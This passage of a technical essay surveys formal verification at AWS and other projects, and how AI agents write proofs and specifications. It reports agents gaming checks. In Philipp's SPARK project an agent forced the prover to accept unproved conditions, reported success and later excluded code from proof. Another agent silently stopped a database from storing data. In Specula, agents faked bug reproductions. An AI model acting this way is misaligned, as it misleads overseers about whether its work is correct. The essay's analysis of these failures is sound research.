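S3's engineers tied the specification more closely to the code when they built ShardStore, which stores customers' data on individual disks. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes full verification as impractical because ShardStore had more than 40,000 lines of Rust, its programmers released changes continuously, and the specification was still changing. In other storage systems, verification had reportedly added three to ten times the size of the code, which for ShardStore would mean roughly 130,000 to 440,000 extra lines.

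The team instead wrote a reference model for each component, a short program that should give the same answers as the real component. For example, one component records where each piece of data is on the disk. The real version uses a complicated tree stored partly in memory and partly on disk, while the model uses an ordinary lookup table. The reference models totaled 450 lines, which was short enough for people to read.

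A test generates a random sequence of operations, such as storing the value 7 under key 3, reclaiming unused disk space, restarting, and reading key 3. It runs each operation on both the real component and the model, then compares their results and stored contents. Reclaiming space does nothing to the model, so the test fails if it changes the real component's contents. The team ran tens of millions of sequences before each release. A tool then shortened any failing sequence to make it easier to understand, in one case from 61 operations to six.

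Crashes required a looser comparison, because a crash may legitimately destroy data that has not reached the disk. If ShardStore had reported a write as safely stored before the crash, the data had to be readable afterwards, unless a later write had replaced it. A system that never reported anything as safely stored would satisfy this rule, so the team also required ShardStore to report every write as safely stored after an orderly shutdown.

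To test concurrent operations, the engineers ran model checkers directly on the Rust code. The checkers tried every order of steps in small pieces of code and a random selection of orders in larger tests.

The checks stopped 16 problems from reaching customers: five in ordinary operation, five involving crashes and six involving simultaneous operations. One of them required an unlikely coincidence. ShardStore begins each chunk of data with two fixed bytes and a random identifier, and repeats the identifier at the end. If a crash destroyed the last two bytes of a chunk, the next chunk could start in their place. If the lost bytes happened to equal the fixed bytes, the damaged chunk looked complete again. The routine that reclaims space then skipped the good chunk after it, and that chunk's data became unreadable. For random bytes, the chance of a match is one in 65,536. A programmer found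 the problem by running the tests before submitting the change for review.

In two of the 16 cases, the reference model itself was wrong. In one, it gave out the same storage location twice, although other code assumed that locations were unique. Even a model of a few hundred lines can contain errors, but here the comparison helped reveal them.

Two formal methods experts worked on this for nine months and a third worked on it for three months, a total of 21 person-months. The models and tests came to about 8,900 lines, a fifth of the size of the code they checked. The experts first wrote the models in specialised modelling languages, then switched to Rust after talking with the programmers who would maintain them. The programmers also used the models as stand-ins for real components in ordinary tests, so when they added a feature, they often had to update the model before their own tests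 would work. After the first versions, programmers with no background in formal methods made almost all the updates to the models.

Bornholt and colleagues knew of no bug that had escaped the checks and reached customers, though AWS was still introducing ShardStore gradually. They describe one bug that the tests should have caught but a human reviewer found instead. A programmer had added a cache, and every test used one so large that it almost always held the requested data. The tests therefore rarely ran the code for data missing from the cache, where the bug was later introduced. Once the team made the cache smaller, the tests found the bug too. The checks did not cover speed, running out of disk space, or crashes during simultaneous operations.

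### Specification errors in aws-c-common

Another way to keep a specification consistent with its code is to run the verifier on the code itself. AWS does this for aws-c-common, a library of basic data structures that its other C libraries use. AWS engineers wrote 169 short specifications in C. Each one sets up the inputs, calls a function and states what must then be true. CBMC, a model checker for C, looks for any input within set size limits that violates the specification, and AWS reruns it whenever the code changes.

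Priya, Zhou and colleagues (*Verifying Verified Code*, 2021) spent a year adapting all 169 specifications to a second verifier and 153 of them to a third. They report no new bugs in the library but describe six errors in the specifications and supporting code, at least three of which had been there for two years or more.

One error concerned a buffer, which has a capacity (the memory reserved for it) and a length (the part in use). A buffer may lack memory only if its capacity is zero, but the specification allowed this whenever its length was zero. It therefore accepted a buffer with a stated capacity of 16 bytes but no memory. Every correct buffer also met the faulty condition, so ordinary tests could not reveal the mistake. The researchers found it when they changed their model of memory allocation so that a request for memory could fail. Their report led AWS to review all its CBMC proofs,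 and the review found many similar problems.

Another specification covered a function that multiplies two numbers and reports an error if the result is too large. The specification was supposed to confirm that the product was too large, but it checked the sum. If the largest allowed number is 255, then 16 × 16 is too large but 16 + 16 is not. The proof succeeded because, to save computing time, AWS had restricted the first number to zero or the maximum, and the mistake made no difference in those cases. AWS then replaced the sum with CBMC's built-in test for whether a product is too large. But CBMC also runs that test in place of the library's function, so the corrected proof compares the test with itself and checks none of the code that customers run.

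In a third specification, the check was inside a condition that could never be true. CBMC's coverage report showed that the check never ran, but people seem to have overlooked this.

Substitute code also hid a possible fault in the library. A function that tests whether a block of memory contains only zeros reads it in a way that breaks a rule of C, so a compiler could reorder the function's operations and produce a wrong answer. CBMC never examined this function because AWS's build settings replaced it with a version written for the verifier, so the proofs covered a different program from the one that runs. Priya and colleagues found the problem by analysing the code as customers compile it, but did not know whether it causes errors in practice.

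The specifications in aws-c-common passed their checks on every change for years, and only people who examined them with different tools and assumptions found the errors. An AI agent using the same verifier and settings would have gotten the same successful results.

### Cedar: proofs about a model, tests of the code

Brooker and Desai think proofs are worth a large investment at critical security boundaries, such as the code that decides who may do what. Cedar is a language for writing such rules. Each rule, called a policy, permits or forbids certain actions, and Cedar combines them as follows:

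*allow* ⇔ (at least one permit policy applies) ∧ (no forbid policy applies)

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of it, such as that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy. They then wrote the production version in Rust and compared it with the model on millions of random inputs. They decided against proving the Rust code directly, because the available tools could not handle enough of the language, and against generating the production code from Lean, because the result would have been hard to debug. The model has 1,673 lines, the proofs have 5,714, and the corresponding Rust code has 11,579.

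Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, all in the validator, which checks policies for certain errors before anyone uses them. One bug made the validator run forever on some inputs. Random testing had missed it because such inputs are extremely rare, but Lean requires a proof that every function finishes, and that proof failed.

Testing found 21 more bugs. Ten came from comparing the Rust code with the Lean model, and 11 from checking properties of the Rust code directly. Eight of those 11 were in the parts that read and format policies, which had no model. Not every bug was in the Rust code. In one case, the Lean model wrongly rejected a valid internet address. In another, the two versions measured the length of text differently. The letter "é", for example, can count as one character or as two bytes. Nobody had decided which measure Cedar should use, and the team eventually removed the feature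 because it confused people.

The engineers also list nine bugs that the random tests missed. In one, the Rust code incorrectly implemented the operator that tests whether a user belongs to a group. Many policies depend on this operator, so the bug could have given the wrong people access, but the engineers fixed it before making Cedar's code public. No proof about the Lean model could have revealed the bug, because it was only in the Rust code.

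Cedar now gets far more testing. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, reports about 100 million comparisons between the model and the code every night, which makes it hard for the two to drift apart by accident. But random testing can miss a fault that very few inputs trigger, so it is not the kind of checker that the argument for trusting AI-written code requires. Test generators that examine the code can find simple faults of this kind much sooner, but someone who deliberately hid such a fault could make it hard for them to find too.

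*Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how AWS went further with another authorisation engine. Engineers wrote a replacement in Dafny and translated it automatically into Java. The proof covers the program itself, so they didn't need random tests to check separately written code against a model. They still had to check that the specification matched the existing engine's behaviour, and eventually compared it with 10¹⁵ samples from production. They could do this because customers had been relying on the old engine for years. A team that asks an AI to build something new has no production data to compare against, so it needs other evidence that its specification is right.

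## AI agents that must prove their code meets a given specification

The developers of many open-source libraries have already written fuzz tests, which can serve as specifications. A fuzz test runs part of a library on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and reports any that crash it. In October 2026, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem turned 239 of these tests, from 123 libraries, into theorems, and Anthropic's model Claude proved them in about 180 million lines of Rocq. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says the work is needed because the usual defences are no longer enough now that AI can easily find and exploit the bugs in most software.

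### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. For an image library, it might run the decoder on the bytes and then release the memory. The test fails if the program crashes, uses memory it shouldn't, or breaks an assertion, which is a condition a programmer wrote into the code and expects always to hold.

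The theorem keeps the entry point but covers every input up to a size limit. If *P* is the compiled program:

for every input *b* smaller than 64 MB, *P* exits normally when run on *b*

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can only ever try a tiny fraction of them.

Suppose an image format uses a four-byte code to announce a comment, and the library copies the comment into a 100-byte buffer without checking its length. Random bytes match the code about once in 4.3 billion tries. Real fuzzers do better because they track which parts of the program each input reaches, but they can still miss rare combinations. A proof must cover the copying step however rarely it runs. Claude would need to show that the comment is at most 100 bytes long, and would find that nothing in the program guarantees it.

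The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that attempting the proofs exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and that Claude prepared fixes for them. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

Claude worked on the compiled machine code, so the proofs don't depend on the compiler being correct. Working at this level also makes them very long. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Together, Claude's proofs are about 900 times as long as the original seL4 proofs, which took 20 person-years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's project took a few weeks. But the seL4 proofs establish what every kernel call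 does, a much stronger result than the absence of crashes.

The theorems describe a model of a RISC-V processor running one single-threaded Linux program that has a fixed amount of memory and contains all its own library code. They don't cover faults caused by interactions between threads, libraries loaded at run time, or hardware errors. Most servers and phones use x86 or Arm processors, so they run different machine code from the code Claude analysed. Fixing a bug in the source code usually fixes it on every processor, but a compiler could still introduce a new one in the x86 version.

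Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete x86 Linux program. Both kinds of proof rely on formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) describes this trusted base as still "huge".

The figure of 239 also leaves out the attempts that failed. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove safe, along with proofs for those that needed no changes. If Claude had to correct a library first, the proof applies to the corrected version, so users of the old version don't benefit until they update.

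### What "does not crash" leaves out

"Exits normally" is a weak, partial specification. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. So would an encryption library that returned the message unencrypted, unless an assertion in the test ruled that out. The laptops that reinstalled their Wi-Fi keys during the KRACK attack did not crash either. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such violations of the implicit rules for how software should work "logic bugs" and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect.

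A proof that rules out crashes and memory errors is still valuable, because attackers often use memory errors to take control of a machine. The specification also took little work, because the tests already existed. Years of fuzzing would probably have exposed any test that failed when it shouldn't, but not one that checked too little. For example, if an entry point discarded every input over 1,000 bytes, the theorem would hold for longer inputs but wouldn't show that the library handles them safely.

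The weakness matters more once an agent changes the code. In the image example, the easiest way to prevent the overflow might be to reject every file that contains a comment. The patched library would satisfy the theorem but fail to open many valid images. Its maintainers would have to catch this by reading the patch or running other tests.

Two other parts of the project used fuller specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a common compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. The researchers also generated an interpreter for a subset of Python, together with a proof that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the usual implementation of the language, behaves. They ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known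 edge cases. As with AWS's authorisation engine, comparison with an existing program provided evidence that the specification was right.

### Security software written in SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote new security software and proved properties of it. They used SPARK, the restricted form of Ada that Praxis had used for SHOLIS and Tokeneer. The software has 77,700 lines, nearly all written by agents, and includes ciphers, key-agreement methods, and prototypes of several network protocols. SPARK's proof tool, GNATprove, proved all 49,280 obligations.

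An agent started from a published standard or a description in plain English. It wrote tests, contracts and code, then ran GNATprove, which reported each condition it could not prove, often with a counterexample. The agent revised its work until GNATprove could prove every condition. Philipp gave general direction and reviewed the results, but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps. Partway through, Philipp switched from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and noticed no change in quality. This fits the idea that the choice of model matters less when a strong checker verifies the code.

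The proofs varied greatly in strength. Those for the hash functions, the AES cipher and one key-agreement method established that the code computes the right result. Those for the protocols and all the quantum-resistant schemes mostly showed only that the program never causes an arithmetic overflow, reads outside an array or uses a variable before setting it.

FrodoKEM is one of these quantum-resistant schemes. To send a secret, it packs the secret's bits into 64 numbers, and the larger versions have to fit more bits into each:

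| Version | Length of secret | Bits needed per number | Bits the agent's code used |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrodoKEM-640 | 128 | 2 | 2 |
| FrodoKEM-976 | 192 | 3 | 2 |
| FrodoKEM-1344 | 256 | 4 | 2 |

At two bits each, 64 numbers hold only 128 bits, so a third of the medium secret and half of the large one do not fit. GNATprove still proved every obligation, because packing two bits instead of three causes no overflow and reads nothing outside an array. The code also passed the smallest version's known-answer tests, which compare its output with published correct values. Only the tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

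Philipp classes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the specification was closer to missing, because the FrodoKEM proofs covered only run-time errors. Adding a contract might not have helped. If the agent had misread the standard and written a contract requiring two bits per number, GNATprove would have accepted that too.

The project ran into several other problems that proof did not solve:

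- In SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, the agent swapped two fields when calculating encryption keys. It joined the values in the order *K*, *X*, *H*, *id*, but the standard requires *K*, *H*, *X*, *id*. The opening handshake worked because it does not depend on this order. The first encrypted packet then failed against OpenSSH, an independent program. If the agent's software had talked only to another copy of itself, both sides would have made the same wrong keys and understood each other perfectly.
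- The proofs did not cover timing leaks. Philipp made two timing tools part of the pass-or-fail checks, but these test the code on particular runs and prove nothing about the rest.
- The automatic provers could not settle two true statements, one about byte positions and one about rearranging bits. They reported only that the statements remained unproved, which gave the agent little to work with. It proved both in Isabelle instead.
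- No proof obligation expressed whether the chat program's windows looked acceptable or moved smoothly, so a person had to judge.

The agent also cheated while working on ML-KEM, the key-agreement standard that libcrux implements. When it could not prove some obligations, it inserted a SPARK command that makes the prover accept a condition without proof, then reported success. Philipp found this during review and added a rule against it to the agent's instructions. Later the agent excluded code from the proofs in many places by marking it as outside SPARK. Automatically banning this marking wouldn't work, because some code, such as network code, has to be outside SPARK. Philipp therefore still relies on written instructions and human review.

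Evasions like these undermine the first premise of the argument for trusting AI-written code, which is that the checker accepts only programs that meet the specification. GNATprove's reasoning was sound, but the agent could choose the assumptions behind it. At a minimum, a tool should list every unproved assumption and all excluded code, and the agent should not be able to edit the list.

### lean-zip: what a round trip guarantees

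lean-zip implements the zlib compression format in Lean. Ten AI agents built it and wrote its proofs. Its best-known theorem states that, for data under 1 GB and any compression level:

*decompress*(*compress*(*data*, *level*)) = *data*

The theorem guarantees that compressing data with lean-zip and then decompressing it loses no data. This theorem alone would also hold for a program that never compressed anything and returned its input unchanged at both steps, though the project has further proofs about the format. The theorem applies only to files that lean-zip has compressed, so it does not cover opening a damaged file or one that an attacker has constructed.

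*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an attempt to break lean-zip in spring 2026. The tester removed the theorems and documentation, because a Claude agent might give up on code it believed to be bug-free, and then had the agent attack the program. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 files imitating known attacks on zlib. It found no memory errors in the verified code.

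It did find two faults elsewhere, both involving the field in a ZIP file that gives the size of the compressed data. Nobody had proved anything about lean-zip's archive reader, which requested that much memory without checking the figure against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file whose size field gave several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore made the program run out of memory and crash.

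The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the code that every Lean program relies on while it runs. To hold *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n*. A 64-bit number can't exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1, and a larger sum wraps around to zero and continues from there. If the file gives its size as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the calculation is:

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23

The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and tried to read vastly more data into them. The proofs assumed the runtime was correct, so they could not have revealed this bug. As in CompCert, the bugs were outside the verified code. But the archive reader is the first part of the program to handle untrusted files, so an attacker would probably start there.

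The proofs remained useful after the agents had finished the first version. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how agents kept rewriting lean-zip to make it faster, with Lean rechecking the proof after every change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust implementation took 5.77, though other libraries were faster still and lean-zip used more memory. People did not have to inspect each optimisation in detail, because a version that lost data could not pass the proof check.

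### How far the cost of proof has fallen

When Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described it as surprisingly good at proofs, but an expert had to guide it through the whole task as a "project manager". By September 2026, Claude needed far less help. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude had an unusually clear specification to work from, because the theorem is a single sentence that mathematicians agreed on centuries ago.

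Philipp gives the only direct comparison of labour. A junior SPARK developer needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write a comparable version of FrodoKEM and prove it free of run-time errors. With an agent, Philipp spent about six hours supervising, a fortieth of the time. Allowing for review and for preparing the agent's instructions raises that to about a twentieth. FrodoKEM, ML-KEM and the SSH prototype together required 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees.

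This is one comparison with one developer, and Philipp calls it illustrative. It also doesn't show what a kernel like seL4 would cost now, because proving that code has no run-time errors is much easier than proving that it does the right thing. Leip's x86 project still combined AI models with expert guidance. Even so, proofs of this kind are clearly getting cheaper. If they cost even a tenth of what they did, many firms that could never justify the expense before will now be able to.

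Proofs that take little effort to produce are already useful for finding bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude to formalise a software kit for building agents, and a few short prompts led to 16 proposed corrections. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that these bugs were real, but argue that such a run does not yet establish that the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions.

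Keles points out that easier proofs also make the word "verified" less informative. When a proof took years, readers could reasonably assume that researchers had not staked their reputations on a trivial property. Now AI may have increased the amount of supposedly verified software a thousandfold, and far fewer people have examined each specification. Keles wants developers to name the properties they have proved instead of calling a whole program verified. Under that rule, anyone calling the faulty FrodoKEM code verified would have had to add "free of run-time errors".

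### The database that stopped storing data

Lorica also mentions a coding agent whose version of a database ran six times as fast because the agent had stopped it from keeping the data. The agent did not draw attention to the change, and the database passed its tests even though it was useless.

A database normally confirms a write only once the data is on disk, so that a power cut can't destroy it. Suppose each write takes 1 millisecond of processing and 5 milliseconds of waiting for the disk. A program that skips the disk is then six times as fast. A test that writes a value and immediately reads it back will still pass, because the value is in memory. The test would have to restart the database between the write and the read to reveal the problem, as AWS's tests of ShardStore did.

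An agent scored only on speed and tests has this task:

choose *P* to maximise *speed*(*P*), provided that *P* passes the tests

Each additional requirement rules out some programs, so it can lower the best possible speed but never raise it. The agent therefore can't improve its score by asking whether the data must survive a power cut. It also gains most by ignoring the unstated requirements that take the most time to meet, and storing data safely is among the slowest things a database does.

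A human engineer who noticed that the disk was the slowest part would probably ask whether customers could accept losing the last second of writes in a crash. Some databases offer that choice. The engineer has reason to ask, even if the answer rules out the fastest design, because they know why people buy databases and may have to explain any lost data to them. Human engineers also cut corners, especially when their employer cares only about the benchmark, but few would deliver a database that stores nothing.

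Real agents are not pure optimisers, and a single anecdote can't show how often they behave that way. Philipp's agents usually responded to failed proofs by improving the code. The first evasion came when an agent could not prove what the checker required. Developers can also tell an agent to stop and ask whenever a requirement is unclear. This probably helps, but it depends on the agent noticing the gap and reporting it.

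The agents that optimised lean-zip also had an incentive to make it faster, but the round-trip theorem prevented them from losing data to do it. A rule like the one AWS tested for ShardStore would do the same for the database:

if the database has confirmed writing *v* under key *k*, and no later write to *k* has begun, then reading *k* after a crash returns *v*

If the checks included this rule, the agent would have to keep the data on disk and find another way to make the code faster. It might then stop keeping a second copy on another machine, because the rule covers a crash but not the loss of the disk.

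## When AI writes the specification as well as the code

People who knew the libraries wrote the fuzz tests behind Anthropic's crash proofs. Most software has no such ready-made statement to prove, so the agent that writes the code often writes the specification too. The checker then compares code and a specification written by the same model, and both can differ from what the user wanted.

### A verifier that accepted nearly everything

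Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced a pipeline that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula had published in 2025, using Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. The model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler turns it into Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the researchers made ten attempts at each. The verifier accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1%. The accepted programs promised very little:

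| Postcondition | Share of accepted programs |
|---|---|
| None | 94.7% |
| Present, but not tied to the separate specification | 3.4% |
| Tied to the separate specification | 1.9% |

If a program has no postcondition, Dafny still proves that the code is well formed and that it finishes, but proves nothing about its answer. The model probably omitted postconditions because the prompt had no instruction to write them. The model copied the prompt's example, which shows a method without a postcondition, followed by some expected results that Dafny assumes while verifying and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues consider the prompt a plausible cause, but they did not test its effect separately from other differences.

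They also warn that the 1.9% does not measure how many programs were wrong. A postcondition such as "the result is twice the input" can be good without referring to a separate specification. Of the programs, 92.6% passed HumanEval's usual tests, but only 77.4% passed a stricter set, so at least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs failed a test. A user who knew only that the verifier had accepted a program would have had almost no help in telling whether it was one of these.

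### The maximum of a list

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A good specification requires the result *r* to be in the list and at least as large as everything else in it:

*r* ∈ *nums*, and *x* ≤ *r* for every *x* in *nums*

Vempaty and colleagues show two ways for a wrong program to pass verification. In the first, the specification file defines the right condition, called MaxCorrect, but the method has no postcondition, so the verifier doesn't check the method against it. In the second, the method has MaxCorrect as its postcondition, but MaxCorrect requires only that the result *r* be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 then passes, although it should return 7 for the list 5, 3, 7.

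An automatic check catches the first case in less than 10 milliseconds by looking for a postcondition that refers to something defined in the separate specification. When the researchers ran it on an early version of their own pipeline, VCG, about 27% of the verified components failed. VCG now rejects components that fail, so every contract it delivers has such a postcondition.

The check can't catch the second case, because the weak MaxCorrect has the link too. The researchers ran VCG's fully verified Rust programs on hidden tests, and 11.5% failed on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Weak specifications may explain these failures, but so could errors in the translation into Rust, the test code or the expected answers, and the figures do not separate these causes.

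On the second benchmark, 1,316 programs passed both verification and the hidden tests. Only 535 of them (40.7%) also passed further checks on their contracts, which tested whether the preconditions were right and whether the postconditions accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Most of these contracts were therefore worse than the code they described, as in IronFleet and several other systems that people had specified.

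That pattern is reassuring only while the builder does more than the contract requires. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) contains a case where a model did not. The task was to sort a list and remove duplicates, and besides being in order, the result had to satisfy this condition for every *x*:

*x* ∈ *result* ⇔ (*x* ∈ *list* and *x* occurs exactly once in *result*)

The model returned an empty list. The specification's writer had used "if and only if", which would have fixed the weak specification for common elements described earlier, but had made the right-hand side depend on the result. If the program leaves out a number, both sides are therefore false and the condition holds.

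### How often machine-written contracts are faithful

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 programs that Verus, a verifier for Rust, had accepted along with machine-written contracts. It checked each contract for vacuity, ran it on examples, and compared it logically with a reference contract. Only 42.3% passed all three checks. One faulty contract, for a function that returns a shortest list from a collection, required the result to have the minimum length but not to come from the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], it allowed the answer [9].

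The 42.3% probably makes the contracts look worse than they were. For 55% of the flagged programs, the only evidence against the contract was that Verus could not prove a logical relation between it and the reference, which does not mean the relation is false. The references were also unreliable. The researchers reviewed 61 suspicious ones and found likely defects in 36. One, for the minimum of an array, did not require the answer to be in the array. Eleven accepted contracts from five models did require it, and ten of them matched the corrected reference. A firmer figure is 23.6%, the share of accepted programs that failed at least one example.

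On tasks where the two models could be compared, Verus accepted 24 percentage points more programs from DeepSeek-Reasoner than from Llama 4 Maverick, but their contracts showed no clear difference in correctness. Several of the models in this study are now old.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. For 77.8% of the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test. GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. The models could often solve the problems they specified wrongly. The researchers had code from GPT-5.3-Codex for 187 of the problems it had specified wrongly, and the code was correct for 153 of them.

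It also matters whether the specification is written before or after the code. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a plain-language requirement and a C program that might be wrong, and asked for a specification. If the program is wrong, a faithful specification should make verification fail. Some wrong programs passed anyway, because the specification was too weak or because the model had copied the program's mistake into it. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve this. A method that reasoned about the program in ordinary language was better at predicting whether the program met its requirement.

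*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that models preserved the intended behaviour in 92% of contracts (preconditions and postconditions), but only 31.4% of the results passed verification by VeriFast, a tool that checks programs that manipulate memory. An agent under pressure to raise the verification rate could do so by weakening the contracts.

### Translators that repair false statements

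In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) found something like this pressure in systems that translate mathematics into Lean. They altered 12,784 steps from correct solutions to make each one false. A faithful translator should turn a false step into a false Lean statement, but many of the translations were provable.

The researchers took a step in which *x* satisfied 3^*x* = 5 and made its result false by changing a 45 to 51. A translator called Kimina had treated *x* as a real number in the original step but made it a whole number in the altered one. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the false result passed vacuously.

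Among the four translators trained for this work, the ones that translated correct steps best also turned false steps into provable statements most often. Cornish and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of training them to produce statements that Lean can prove. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did this much less. The study covers mathematics, not software, but a software team could create the same incentive by rewarding an agent for specifications that verify.

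Unfaithful translations can be hard to spot by reading. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example of a theorem about maximum values whose Lean translation has two phrases in the wrong order. The effect is like changing "someone in the room is at least as tall as everyone else" to "for everyone in the room, someone is at least as tall". The second statement is true of any room, because each person is as tall as themselves.

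### Models of real systems

The contracts above describe single functions. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models describe whole systems in TLA+, the language AWS uses for its designs. The benchmark has eleven tasks, from a simple lock to Etcd and ZooKeeper, which keep data consistent across many servers. It scores each TLA+ model in four stages: whether its syntax is valid, whether it runs, whether it matches recorded runs of the real code, and whether it satisfies known invariants.

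The benchmark's developers report newer results in SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?*. Leading language models scored near 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on agreement with the code and 41% on invariants. When the developers asked Claude to specify Etcd's version of Raft, a protocol for keeping servers' records identical, it wrote a professional-looking specification that was close to the one in the original Raft paper but had little to do with Etcd.

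A TLA+ model of ZooKeeper written by Claude Sonnet mishandled the votes servers cast to choose a leader. In the real code, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but the model kept both. Suppose one of five servers switches its vote from A to B while two others vote for A. The real count for A is two, but the model could count three, a majority. Model checking would then report failures that cannot happen in the real code.

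The second error made the model too strict. If a real server receives a message from a later voting round, it moves to that round and then processes the message. The TLA+ model rejected the message. It therefore left out states that the real system enters in every election, and checking the model could not have revealed any bug in those states.

### Specula: 249 bugs from imperfect models

The 46% is for language models without a system built around them to correct their mistakes. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, built such a system:

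1. Agents read the code, its history and its bug reports, then write invariants and a TLA+ model.
2. They add logging to the real program, run it, and correct the model if it does not allow what happened.
3. TLC, the TLA+ model checker, searches the model for a state that breaks an invariant.
4. For each violation, an agent writes a test that tries to force the real program through the same steps.

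The second and third steps each catch mistakes that the other can miss. An agent can make a model match any recording by letting the model do almost anything. One agent modelling the database Kudu let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. The model reproduced the recording, but it also let a delayed message delete data the servers had already agreed to keep. TLC reported the violation, and the agent changed the model to overwrite only conflicting entries.

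Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, including MongoDB, and 207 of them were new. The researchers reported 89, of which developers confirmed 68 and fixed 24. One was a deadlock that had been in GCC's library for parallel programs since 2021. TLC exposed 200 of the 249, and the agents found the rest while reading and modelling the code. A check typically took under four hours and cost $57. Human experts used to spend months on such a model. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs, while Claude Code with the same language model found two on its own.

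The agents made many mistakes. They had to repair the TLA+ model for every system and the invariants for 36 of them. Of the violations that reached the fourth step, 47.5% were real bugs and 48.8% were errors in the model or its invariants. Specula could tolerate these errors because it could test each suspected bug against a running program.

Specula worked less well with a weaker language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, finding only 10 of the 62 bugs. In six cases, the agent violated its instructions by putting the running program into an illegal state to fake a reproduction of a bug. The researchers saw no such violations with Claude Opus 4.8.

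### Why finding bugs is easier than ruling them out

A bug report needs only one real example. Once a test makes the actual program deadlock, it no longer matters whether the model that suggested the test was accurate. A clean result is different, because it depends on everything the model might have left out. Let *R* be everything the real program can do and *M* everything the model allows. If TLC searches the whole model and finds no violation, the real program is safe only if:

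*R* ⊆ *M*

and only if the invariants describe everything that counts as a failure. Specula compares the model with a set of recorded runs, *T*, and so establishes only that *T* ⊆ *M*. The ZooKeeper model that refused messages from later rounds could have produced a clean result while missing a fault that occurs in ordinary elections. Cheng, Su and colleagues acknowledge that a bug can escape through gaps of this kind, and that the invariants may not cover every property a system should have.

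Another weakness is that for 87% of the invariants, the agents cited the program's own code and comments as evidence, often together with bug reports or other sources. An invariant drawn from the code can expose inconsistencies in it, but may also treat a consistent mistake as intended. The agents correctly judged one behavior of MongoDB to be intended. It can be set to confirm a write before the data is on disk, and the agents saw from the revision history that this was deliberate, so they used a weaker invariant than the usual one for Raft. But if an agent reasoned the same way about the database that another agent had sped up by no longer keeping the data, it might conclude that losing data was a design choice.

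### Running specifications on examples

Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is right. Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" to mean turning informal wishes into specifications that a machine can check, from a few tests to a full formal contract. One way to judge such a specification before any code exists is to run it on examples and see whether it accepts each right answer and rejects altered versions of it.

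For the list 5, 3, 7, the maximum is 7, and altered answers might be 0, 5, 8 and −1. The weak condition *r* ≥ 0 correctly accepts 7 but rejects only one of the four altered answers, −1. The full condition rejects all four, because 0, 8 and −1 are not in the list and 5 is smaller than 7.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues took many of their wrong answers from real contest entries that other competitors had broken. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 77% of the time when its specifications only had to accept valid cases, but 58% when they also had to reject invalid ones. Asking an AI to judge the specifications was less reliable than testing them against examples. The same model approved 49 of 191 specifications that the examples had shown to be wrong. Human experts miss such errors too. They had labelled the specification for common elements "strong", even though an empty list satisfies it.

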